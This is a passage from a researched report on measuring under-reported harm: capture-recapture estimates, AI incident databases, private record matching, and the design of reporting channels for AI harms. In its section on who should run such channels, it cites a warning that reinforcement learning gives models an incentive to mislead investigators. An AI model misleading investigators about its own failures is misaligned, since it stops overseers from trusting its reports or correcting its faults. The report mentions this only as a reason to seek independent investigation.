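The best-known application to a hidden population in a rich country is Bernard Silverman's 2014 estimate, for the British government, of the number of potential modern slavery victims in the UK. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) explains his method. The National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims in 2013 from more than 100 organisations, which the researchers grouped into five lists: local authorities, charities, police, other government bodies and the general public. Only 221 people (8%) were on more than one list. The estimated total was 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10,000 to 13,000, so the agency knew of roughly a quarter of potential victims. The figure formed part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

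The lists were not independent. People known to a local authority were more likely to be known to charities and the police. Bales and colleagues think this may be due to referrals, especially of children, whom authorities can refer without their consent. Charities and government bodies had fewer people in common than independent lists would, perhaps because some charities were reluctant to share information or some victims avoided officials. Reports from the public often lacked the details needed to match them to other records. The log-linear model adjusts for links between pairs of lists, but Bales and colleagues called their conclusions tentative because the assumptions were hard to verify.

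Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) challenged both the estimate and its precision in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. The original analysis included links between pairs of lists only if they were statistically significant, then calculated the confidence interval as if those links had been chosen in advance. When Whitehead and colleagues included all ten possible links, the estimate barely changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761.

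They then tested both procedures on 10,000 simulated datasets in which 8,432 victims were missing from every list. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true number 95% of the time. The intervals from the model with all ten links contained it 94.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the original procedure. The original procedure also estimated 12,193 missing victims on average, about 45% too many.

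Whitehead and colleagues' second objection was that the original model set links among three lists at once to zero. Another standard way of choosing terms kept two of these links and gave a total of 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. This interval doesn't overlap with the original one, and they saw no real basis for preferring either analysis. They also ran simulations with three-way links and only 648 missing victims. The original procedure estimated 12,782 missing on average, and none of its intervals contained the true number. The test was harsh, because the figure of 648 came from a model that fitted the data so loosely that its own interval ran from 7 to 61,629, but the data could not rule it out.

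Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Silverman had already reexamined his own estimate in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of fitting a model might select one of them. He proposed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on the datasets he tried. Whitehead and colleagues object that this method also sets the three-way links to zero, so no amount of data could reveal them.

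Binette and Steorts checked such estimates against known numbers. Local authorities had listed 94 of the British victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers treated the 94 as unknown and estimated it from how those 40 were spread across the other lists. They did the same with other lists and with data from the Netherlands and Australia, for 11 tests in all. In the 10 tests with overlap, the typical estimate was 14% to 39% too low, depending on the method. The 95% intervals contained the true number 90% of the time for the best method and 60% for the worst.

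Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging but acknowledge an important weakness. Everyone in the tests was on at least one list, so the tests leave out the people who are hardest to find. Their other checks went less well. A slightly stricter threshold for including a link widened one interval for Britain from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. A few more or fewer victims in the data would also have greatly widened the narrower interval, which Binette and Steorts concluded was apparently a fluke.

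The British data therefore support a total several times the known number much better than they support the range of 10,000 to 13,000. Whitehead and colleagues would stop estimating the total and track the number of known victims instead, since a change in the known number probably reflects a change in the true one. But the known number can also rise because more victims come forward, as seems to have happened in the American hate crime survey. Reviewers who compared methods for Britain in Policing Insight still rate multiple systems estimation among the best, along with sampling and carefully designed surveys. They add that Britain needs a new estimate because the number of offences that count as modern slavery has grown since 2015.

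### Deaths in Peru's armed conflict

Between 1980 and 2000, Peru's government fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used six lists, which together named 21,951 people killed, to estimate that 69,280 had died in total. It attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path and 30% to the state.

The lists differed sharply in whose victims they recorded. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, show that the state was responsible for 92% of the deaths on one human rights organisation's list and the Shining Path for 2%. On the commission's own list, the Shining Path was responsible for 51%. Of the 9,336 Shining Path victims on any list, 9,034 were on the commission's, so there was little overlap from which to estimate how many were missing. The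 commission instead estimated the combined number of people killed by the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted its estimate for the state alone, which gave a Shining Path total of 31,331.

Silvio Rendón criticized this procedure as unusual. The commission had divided Peru into 59 areas. He made direct estimates in the nine that had enough data, then extrapolated to the other 50, and estimated that the Shining Path caused 18,341 deaths. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which had worked on the original estimate, replied in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the nine areas were unrepresentative and that the commission's method performed better in statistical comparisons. It also argued that Rendón's estimates were lower than the number of killings since documented in interviews. But it conceded that better data and methods could improve the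 2003 work.

Rendón answered that the number of documented Shining Path victims had reached 17,687, which was closer to his estimate than to the commission's. This is a weak defence, because documented deaths are a minimum count. If his estimate were right, the lists would already include 96% of everyone the Shining Path killed. The lists also include 3,216 victims whose killers are unknown. If the Shining Path killed just over a fifth of them, the documented deaths alone would exceed his total, and it was responsible for 56% of the deaths with a known perpetrator.

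Manrique-Vallier and colleagues made new estimates with a seventh list, compiled by a government ministry. The seven lists named 34,962 people. Their cautious estimate of the total was 58,234 and their more liberal one 65,958, so the commission's figure may have been 5% to 19% too high. They also confirmed that the Shining Path had killed more people than the state.

Their analysis shows how much unequal capture can distort a total. When they treated the country as a single area, they estimated that the state had killed 33,840 people. When they divided it into 12 regions, the estimate fell to 17,621. They later subdivided some regions, and to avoid choosing boundaries that gave a convenient result, two researchers ran the calculations while the third drew the boundaries without seeing the results.

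They also assumed that victims fell into hidden groups with different chances of appearing on each list. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably recover the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as hidden groups. Seven lists are enough for at most three groups, but the Peruvian model allowed for more, so its totals may still be right but have no mathematical guarantee.

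### Why the overlap between AI databases would mislead

The incident databases AIID and AIAAIC violate several of the same method's assumptions, and some of the resulting errors would raise the estimate while others would lower it. Anyone can download entries from both databases. As of May 2024, AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

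The two databases are not independent, because both rely heavily on the news. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 harmful incidents, 1,000 of which reach the news, and each database independently records half of those. Each then has 500 entries, with 250 in common, and the estimate is 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000, which is the number of incidents that reached the news. The other 9,000, like the 150 members of group B who contact nobody, had no chance of appearing in either database. Adding the OECD's monitor would not help, because it also relies on news.

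The databases also take entries from each other. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's 657 incidents. Like the helpline's referrals to the clinic, these submissions make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Differences in definition, by contrast, raise the estimate, because entries that only one database would accept make that database longer without adding to the overlap. AIAAIC, for example, covers controversies as well as incidents. It has an entry about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures, and Agarwal and Nene point out that whether this counts as an AI incident depends on the definition.

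The databases may also split the same events into different numbers of entries. If one database in the example above split each of 50 shared incidents into five entries, it would have 700 entries instead of 500, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,400 even though the incidents were the same. The number of people behind an entry varies even more. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many separate harms lay behind AIID's 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots and suicide or self-harm. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of them in a few general stories.

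Even finding the entries that appear in both databases would be difficult. Agarwal and Nene count only six fields that the two share: an identification number, a headline, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. The identification numbers differ between databases, so someone would have to match entries by comparing their descriptions. If all these errors happened to cancel out, the estimate could look reasonable, but nobody would know whether it was right.

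### Lists that would work better

Useful lists would record people instead of news stories, and would concern one kind of harm in one place over a fixed period, such as refusals of valid housing benefit claims in one city in the first half of a year. The lists should also reach people in different ways. A legal clinic's client list and the benefit agency's list of reversed refusals would overlap too much, because the clinic files many of the appeals. Either list would pair better with one from a food bank that asks every visitor about refused claims, since its visitors need not have complained to anyone.

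The best second list would be a random sample of everyone harmed. The two-list formula then works even if the first list is badly biased, because every harmed person has the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose auditors recheck a random selection of the agency's decisions about group B and find 50 people wrongly refused, 8 of whom are among the 40 on the helpline's list. The estimate is 40 × 50 / 8 = 250. This includes the 150 people who contacted nobody, because the auditors sampled from the agency's files, not from complaints.

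Auditors who know what fraction of decisions they checked could also estimate the total by scaling up the 50 wrong refusals they found. They would still need the overlap to calculate the helpline's reporting rate, which is 8/50, or 16%. If that rate stayed stable, the city could use it to interpret the helpline's figures in months without an audit. However, at a harm rate of 0.5%, auditors would have to check about 10,000 decisions to find that many wrong refusals. An audit of official records would also miss harms that leave no trace there, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions.

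Whichever lists researchers choose, they should decide how to combine them before seeing the results, and explain how cases pass from one organisation to another. Whitehead and colleagues warn that repeated use can undermine the method, because agencies that regularly compare their lists will notice inconsistencies and start to cooperate, which makes the lists less independent.

### Matching people without exposing them

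Identifying people who appear on more than one list usually requires their names. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues could not use the Peruvian commission's published data, which were anonymized. They had to obtain the victims' names under an agreement with the national ombudsman, then compare names, dates and places across nearly 50,000 records.

The people on those lists were dead, but for living members of a stigmatized group, a combined list is more dangerous than separate ones. A helpline's records may show only that a woman asked about a bank account, and a clinic's only that she has HIV. The combined list shows both facts, and a court or hacker could obtain them from one place. People who learn that services compare records may also give false names. The resulting missed matches will make the estimate least accurate for the groups with the most to fear.

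One safeguard is to keep names from the people who do the statistics. In Britain, analysts at the National Crime Agency matched victims across the lists on secure computers and gave each one a number, and the published analysis used only counts for each combination of lists. But small counts can still reveal a person's identity. In the published table, exactly one person was known to a local authority, a charity, the police and another government body, and someone familiar with the case might recognise it.

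Organisations can also match records without exchanging names. Each one turns a person's name and date of birth into a code, using the same formula and secret key, and sends only the codes to a third party that doesn't have the key. Identical details produce identical codes, so the third party can count the matches. Without a key in the process, anyone could run a list of common names through the formula and see which codes matched.

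A weakness of this method is that changing one letter produces a completely different code. A version that tolerates spelling differences breaks each name into pairs of letters and encodes the pairs. "Maria" becomes *ma*, *ar*, *ri* and *ia*, while "Marie" becomes *ma*, *ar*, *ri* and *ie*. The two names share three of their four pairs, so software can flag them as a possible match. But preserving similarity also leaks information about the names, and an attacker who knows which names are common can sometimes work out which codes belong to them.

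Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, lets two organisations learn how many people appear on both of their lists without revealing to anyone who those people are. It still needs rules about what each side may submit, because an organisation that submitted a list with one name on it would learn from the count, 0 or 1, whether that person was on the other list.

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by asking people which services they have used. Health agencies estimate the number of sex workers or drug injectors this way and call it the multiplier method:

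*N* = number of people on the helpline's list / share of harmed people in a survey who say they called the helpline

If a helpline lists 40 harmed people, and a food bank finds 25 harmed people, 4 of whom say they called the helpline, the estimated total is 40 / 0.16 = 250. Neither organization has to share names, because the helpline reports only its total and the food bank counts only the harmed people it finds and how many of them say they called. Like the two-list formula, this method assumes that the harmed people the food bank finds are as likely to have called the helpline as other harmed people. It also assumes that they answer truthfully. If one of the four callers denied having called, the estimate would rise to 333.

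## Trials of reporting channels and the protection of people who report

Surveys, audits and overlap estimates can show how much harm a record misses, but they don't make anyone more willing to report. Organisations have tried to encourage reporting with training, immunity, intermediaries and several kinds of secrecy. Most studies of these measures counted reports. A higher count is weak evidence that previously silent people came forward, because reports can double when people who already complain do so more often.

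### Training doctors to report side effects

*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 randomised trials of training health professionals and pooled the five with complete figures on reports. Training multiplied the odds of reporting a side effect by 4.7 (95% interval 2.5 to 9.1). Four of the five trials were in Portugal and the other was in Spain, and their results differed widely.

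| Odds of reporting, compared with untrained professionals | After 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 17.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Telephone call | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Chance could explain the telephone results after the first four months. The workshops' effect lasted longer, and the extra reports weren't all trivial. In Figueiras's 2006 trial, two half-hour sessions with Portuguese doctors increased total reports about tenfold, serious ones sixfold and unexpected ones thirtyfold, although the interval for the last figure is wide, from 5 to 201.

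Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011) tested a cheaper method in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*. They randomised 151 Swedish primary care units and sent half of them three one-page letters over a year, which made no significant difference to the number of reports. By contrast, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a programme of posters, lectures and reminders at one hospital, where the odds of reporting were 74 times those at two comparison hospitals. The effect faded during the study, and because only one hospital had the programme, much of the difference could be due to other features of that hospital.

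These trials trained the people who file reports, and the review excluded any trials aimed at patients. The trials also counted reports rather than the patients they concerned, so they don't show whether trained doctors began to report for patients they used to disbelieve. The trials do support training the welfare advisers and clinic staff who might report AI harms for others, with a refresher every few months.

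### Immunity for pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives pilots a personal reason to report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and tells NASA within ten days can usually avoid the penalty if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA's staff can phone the pilot with questions before they remove the name from the record, so they don't keep an identity that somebody could later demand.

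Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did. They credit its success to the immunity, NASA's lack of power over airlines, and the FAA's decision to involve pilots and airlines early in the design. But nobody ran a trial, and the reporting rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reportable mistakes pilots made.

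NASA also runs a copy of the system, a confidential scheme for reporting near misses on American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted administrator were evidently not enough when employers could keep their workers out of the scheme. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because developers compete harder and have been reluctant to share technical information.

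Similar immunity could help a caseworker who approved a wrong automated decision or an engineer who skipped a test, but not a claimant who lost a benefit, because the claimant faces no penalty that could be waived.

### Third-party centres for hate crime

In Britain, people who don't want to go to the police can report a hate crime at a third-party centre, such as a library, advice bureau or community group. Staff there can pass the report on. The centres spread after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, and how the police failed in investigating it.

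Few people use third-party hate crime reporting centres. The Scottish Government's *Understanding and Tackling Barriers to Reporting Hate Crime* cites a 2016 evaluation in which 89.4% of 146 centres described themselves as inactive or "not very active" (one or two reports in the previous year). Wong, Christmann and colleagues, in *Reality versus rhetoric*, surveyed centres in two areas of England. About half of the 21 centres in the first area had received no reports in a year. Only five of the 14 in the second area had received any, though some of the 14 had opened partway through the year.

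Britain has mostly tested what happens when a government adds a duty to busy organisations without paying for it, so these results don't show that intermediaries can't work. None of the centres that answered treated hate crime reporting as its main business, and only one had money set aside for it. In the first area, about a third of staff had received training in the past year. Many victims also don't know that the centres exist. In a 2025 Glasgow survey, 78% of respondents were unaware that they could report abuse through one.

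Ten centres received as many reports as Wong and colleagues expected, and nine of the ten passed every report on. It is unknown whether the people who made those reports would otherwise have stayed silent. Wong and colleagues found no consistent method for judging whether such centres raise reporting, and Fitch-Bartlett and Healy, in *Evaluating hate crime third party reporting services*, note that research has rarely gone beyond counting how often people use them. A simple improvement would be to ask each person, "Would you have told the police if this centre did not exist?" The answers would be imperfect, but they would help show whether the centres lead to reports that would not otherwise be made.

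### Keeping complaints away from immigration authorities

A firewall is a rule that bars an agency from passing a complainant's details to immigration officials or the police. It should help people who mainly fear what the state will do with their name. In one study that the Scottish Government cites, all the refugees and asylum seekers saw the possible effect on their immigration status as a major concern about contacting the police.

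The best evidence comes from the opposite policy, the Secure Communities programme, which checked the immigration status of people who were arrested. EconoFact reports that after the programme began, the share of crimes that Hispanic victims reported to the police fell from 33% to 24%. Reporting by other victims did not change, so a general loss of faith in the police is an unlikely explanation. Crime against Hispanic people rose by 16%.

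Taken at face value, these figures mean that reports from Hispanic victims fell by about 16%, since 1.16 × 24/33 is 0.84. A fall of that size in one group could easily go unnoticed in police totals for the whole population. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026), a later version of the research, concludes that the drop in reporting drove the increase in crime, presumably because offenders learned that these victims were unlikely to call the police. A landlord or lender might similarly take less care over software errors that affect people who never complain.

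The Dallas study of the 2015 change in enforcement found that reporting also rose when the danger of deportation eased. So fear of deportation keeps people silent, and how much they report changes with the danger. This doesn't yet show that a firewall works, because the people it protects have to hear about the rule, believe it, and trust that the next government won't repeal it while the agency still has their names. Deleting names after follow-up protects people better than promising not to share them.

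### Holding a report until someone else makes one

An escrow system stores a complaint and acts on it only when a second person accuses the same party, so that nobody has to go first. Cheng and Hsiaw (2020) give a theoretical reason to expect this to help. In their model, victims underreport a manager's misconduct when it is widespread, because each would be safer with corroboration but can't be sure that the others will report.

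Callisto, an American non-profit organisation, runs an escrow for sexual assault survivors at universities. As Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) explain, a survivor writes an encrypted account, which she can keep private, and may enter an identifier for the assailant, such as a social media name. If another survivor enters the same identifier, the system alerts a legal counsellor, who contacts each of them separately. The survivors then decide whether to meet, report or do nothing.

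Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat Callisto's figure that early users were six times more likely to report. This doesn't show that the system caused anyone to report, because a survivor who looks for a place to record an assault is probably closer to reporting than one who doesn't. In 2017–18, Callisto found that users sent 13.7% of completed records to their university and entered 30.1% for matching. The New York Health Foundation, a funder, counted 280 records in one academic year, with 87 entered for matching and more than 30 reported to university officials. In a later two-year pilot, 15% of the entries for matching found a match, and 74% of users said they belonged to a marginalized group, according to Callisto. The system attracts people from such groups, but nobody has published a comparison of its users with similar survivors who lacked access to it.

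An escrow also has a drawback, because one report is no longer enough to prompt action. Suppose an assailant has six victims, each with a 5% chance of reporting independently. The chance that at least one reports is 26%, but the chance that at least two do is 3%. The escrow would have to raise each victim's chance of reporting to about 17% for the chance of at least two reports to reach 26%.

AI systems usually harm more people, so an escrow is more likely to receive the matching reports it needs. In group B from the opening section, 250 people suffered harm and 0.5% reported it, so the chance of at least one report was 71%. An escrow that needed two reports would have the same chance of receiving them if it doubled the reporting rate to 1%, and a 96% chance if it raised the rate to 2%. Agreeing on what the escrow should match is harder, since two tenants rejected by the same software may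 know only the names of their landlords.

J-PAL's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a field experiment with an escrow at a helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh, and notes that little is known about how well escrows work in practice. The experiment's results should be more informative than Callisto's user figures.

### Making a "yes" deniable

The clearest evidence of reaching people who don't usually report also comes from Bangladesh's garment industry. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. Interviewers asked some workers directly. They told others that the system would record every "yes" correctly but change one in five "no" answers to "yes" at random. A supervisor who saw leaked data therefore could not tell who had accused him.

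| Share of workers reporting in the past year | Asked directly | With random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% |

The second column leaves out the false "yes" answers that the system created. The correction is

true share of "yes" answers = (recorded share − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

If 60 of 1,000 workers answer "yes", the system changes about 188 of the other 940 answers to "yes" and records about 248 "yes" answers in total. The formula then gives (0.248 − 0.2)/0.8, or 6%.

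Because Boudreau and colleagues assigned workers at random, both groups should have suffered about the same amount of harassment. The extra reports must therefore come from people who would have said "no" if asked directly. Some could be false accusations, which the method also makes deniable, but fear better explains why reports of physical harassment quadrupled while reports of threats rose by less than half. Neither chatting to build trust nor leaving out questions about the worker's team or supervisor had a significant effect.

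Randomised response, an older method, has people roll a die to decide whether to answer truthfully or just say "yes". Boudreau and colleagues avoided it because frightened people often ignore the instruction to say "yes". In their version, the computer changes some answers to "yes", so nobody can opt out, but workers have to trust whoever runs it.

The drawback is that no one can act on a single answer. In the example above, only 60 of the 248 recorded accusations are real, so a given one has a 24% chance of being true. Employers could use the results to decide that a factory has a problem but not to discipline a supervisor. A legal aid office could not use them to find the clients who need an appeal.

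Rare harms are also hard to detect this way. If an office asks 600 people and three have suffered harm, the computer will add about 120 false answers, give or take about 10, so the three real cases can't be distinguished from random variation. Fixing the number of changed answers in advance, as Boudreau and colleagues tried to do within each team, removes most of this variation but gives less protection if the data leak.

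### When a better channel makes harm appear to rise

Any reporting channel that works will make the harm look more common, just as publicity about a drug increases reports of its side effects. A company or minister who looks only at the number of reports will regret opening the channel.

One way to separate increased reporting from increased harm is to track a second harm whose true frequency is stable. Suppose a benefits agency opens a confidential hotline, and monthly complaints about wrongful refusals rise from 40 to 120 while those about lost post rise from 100 to 200. If post is lost no more often than before, the hotline doubled reporting, and the remaining factor of 1.5 may be a real increase in wrongful refusals. This assumes that the hotline encouraged both complaints equally. Confidentiality should encourage the more embarrassing complaint more, so the comparison harm needs to be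 about as hard to admit as the harm being studied.

The agency could also open the hotline at ten of its 20 offices, chosen at random, and at the other ten six months later. If, before the others get it, complaints triple at the first ten and rise by 20% at the others, the hotline accounts for a factor of 3/1.2, or 2.5, and the 20% reflects something that happened everywhere. Clients of the later offices might hear about the hotline and call it anyway, which would make its effect look smaller.

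The most direct way to measure the reporting rate is to run a survey alongside the channel, like the victim survey that measured harm separately from reporting under Secure Communities. But surveys work poorly for rare harms. If 0.5% of a group has suffered harm, a survey of 2,000 members will find about ten people who were harmed, far too few to distinguish a reporting rate of 5% from one of 15%.

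Better reporting can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Kesari measured an outcome outside the reporting system, so an increase in breach reports could not hide the improvement. Anyone who opens a channel for reporting AI harm should also choose, beforehand, an outcome measured outside the channel, such as the share of refusals that a random audit finds to be wrong.

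### False reports, retaliation and small groups

Protections for people who report also make it safer to report falsely. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, 2% to 10% of sexual assault reports at US universities are false, while about 80% of assaults go unreported. On those figures, unreported assaults far outnumber false reports, but false reports still hurt the people they accuse. *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which many respondents opposed interviewing job applicants who had once been under investigation, even when the investigation had found no misconduct. A complaint about an AI product may also name a landlord or caseworker, whose career could suffer.

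Some people attack the reporting channel itself. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger report that assailants often enter their own identifiers into Callisto, presumably to see whether anyone has named them. The counsellor therefore checks each account before telling anyone about a match. Other people uploaded terabytes of files to run up the organisation's costs, and Callisto stopped accepting attachments. An AI company could similarly flood a rival's complaint line, or its own, with false reports to make the real ones harder to find.

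Coordinated complaints can still be made in good faith. Fifty similar complaints in one evening could come from a competitor or from a meeting of tenants who have just learned what the software does. An administrator can check a random sample against documents, such as refusal letters, and keep the rest in the record with a note, because deleting the whole batch would punish people for organising.

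Retaliation is harder to measure because people who expect it are less likely to report. Campus Safety Magazine's *Know Your IX Releases Findings from Student Survivor Survey* describes a survey by the campaign group Know Your IX, in which 10% of student survivors said that the person they accused had filed a complaint against them in return. Half of those survivors took leave or changed schools. Survivors who got in touch with a campaign group may have had worse experiences than most, but even one or two known cases can deter many people from reporting. Wei and Heim add that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous reporting systems.

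People who report can reasonably fear being identified when their group is small. Suppose a charity publishes, without giving a name, that an HIV-positive man in his sixties complained about an automated refusal at a certain office in March. If the office refused only two such men that month, its staff have an even chance of guessing who complained. The charity could publish only the year and the city, but an investigator would then struggle to find the faulty decision.

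Most protections involve some version of this trade-off.

| Protection | Who can no longer identify the reporter | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no name or contact details | The administrator | No questions, help or reply; one person can file many reports |
| Case number and password for a private message box | The administrator, unless the device gives the person away | The reporter must remember to come back |
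| An advocate who files the report | The agency or company | The advocate holds the name, and a court may demand it |
| Deleting the name after follow-up | Anyone who later obtains the record | Nobody can ask a question that arises afterwards |
| Leaving out the office, team or date | Colleagues and local officials | Nobody can trace the fault to its source |
| Random changes to answers | Anyone who sees one person's answer | Nobody can help or investigate an individual |

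Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests testing these protections before paying for them. Leaving out the worker's team and supervisor brought in no significant number of extra reports, yet it made it impossible to learn how many supervisors were responsible. That information mattered. Where the survey did record teams, it found sexual harassment in 40% of them, which ruled out dismissing a few bad managers as a solution. Only 8% of those teams had more than one victim in the survey, so a rule that required two accusers would have missed most cases. (The survey reached about seven workers per team on average, and the true figure must be higher.)

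People can also wait to give their names. The US military's sexual assault office, DoD SAPRO, runs a helpline that takes anonymous contacts, and says it is often the first step towards an official report. People can get advice and judge whether the staff are trustworthy before deciding whether to identify themselves. A helpline for AI harm could work the same way, and could count anonymous contacts even if they never lead to a report.

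### Channels for AI harm in late 2026

California has the most official reporting channel open to the public in the United States. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where anyone can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, so an advocate could file a report for somebody else. The page doesn't mention demographic questions or replies to people who report, and a confidential report may still require a name.

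SB 53, the law behind the portal, mainly covers disasters, so the portal would be of little use to most stigmatized people. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law leaves out racism, sexism and the systems governments use to score people and refuse them services. Under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

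New York's channel opens no earlier than January 1, 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. Reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, members of the public will be able to report, and each report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. To give those reasons, a frightened person will have to make a legal argument. Reports don't have to identify who was harmed, so the state won't be able to tell which groups its channel fails to reach.

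Demographic questions can deter the people they are meant to count, so the channel's operators could instead ask which organisation, if any, helped with the report. If twenty reports came through a migrant centre and none through a needle exchange, the operators would know roughly where the gaps are without asking anyone to describe themselves.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept submissions from anyone, about a wider range of harms, but they mostly rely on published accounts, so a person whose story hasn't been published has little to submit. They also can't order a company to respond or to correct a decision. Charities acting for anonymous clients can file a complaint under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, but it must allege a breach of the Act.

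Specialised helplines are closer to what a stigmatized person might use. In Britain, *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* (Mortimer, 2025) has a separate section on synthetic sexual images, and the charity that runs the helpline also works with the police. Callers want help with an image, and the helpline records any AI harm in the course of helping them. This probably serves them better than filling in a form for the benefit of researchers.

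Wei and Heim found that not every AI developer has a way for users or the public to report harm, and that the existing forms don't always ask what the harm was. China has required providers of generative AI to set up channels for user complaints since 2023. Companies can recognise a user who writes back by her account, but people harmed by someone else's use of AI, such as a woman in a sexual deepfake or a tenant whose landlord bought the software, have no account.

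Hearing back matters to people who report. In a Scottish police inspectorate survey cited in a Scottish Government review, 73.5% of people who had reported a hate crime said they had received no regular updates. "If victims aren't kept informed they just won't bother next time," one respondent wrote. The same review describes a study in which contact from a community police officer unconnected to the case reduced the number of victims who withdrew by 12% to 15%. People who run a reporting channel for AI harm could tell those who report that somebody read the report, how many others reported the same thing, and what the company answered, even when they can't solve the problem.

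### Who should run them

People tend to complain to whoever they deal with most directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For a chatbot, the most direct contact is usually the company that runs it, which can also search its logs and fix the fault. Wei and Heim therefore see a use for channels run by developers.

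Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, put much more weight on independence. They are responding to New York's law, which they think gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Developers can't see what goes wrong when people run openly released models on their own machines, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They also call for strong rules on conflicts of interest and for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. They warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, which is a reason not to rely on a company's chatbot to explain its own failure.

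A regulator can compel answers, but Wei and Heim point out that the power to punish deters people from reporting their own mistakes. Regulators may also not want to invite reports that make them look negligent. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account, since one system rarely does both well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that an independent body collect compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and that a separate agency investigate the serious cases.

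None of these proposals is designed around people who are afraid of the state. These people already go to community organisations, which gives those organisations an advantage that developers and regulators can't easily acquire. Britain's experience with hate crime centres suggests that this advantage is not enough on its own. Wong and colleagues describe the choice between a few well-funded centres with trained staff and many small ones close to the people they serve, but they found no good evidence about which works better.

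The disagreement narrows if different organisations do different parts of the job. A needle exchange or legal clinic could take a client's report, keep the client's name and help them. An independent office could combine reports from many of these places and look for patterns. The developer would receive enough detail to find the fault, and a regulator would set a deadline for the developer to respond. Wei and Heim describe a precedent for the independent office, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and sends each to the right agency.

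Funding is still a weak point in this arrangement. A clinic that records harms for a national system does extra work that brings its clients little benefit, and a developer that paid for the work would gain influence over it. Public funding per trained worker, rather than per report, would avoid rewarding clinics for inflating the count and would keep a clinic open through a year without reports.
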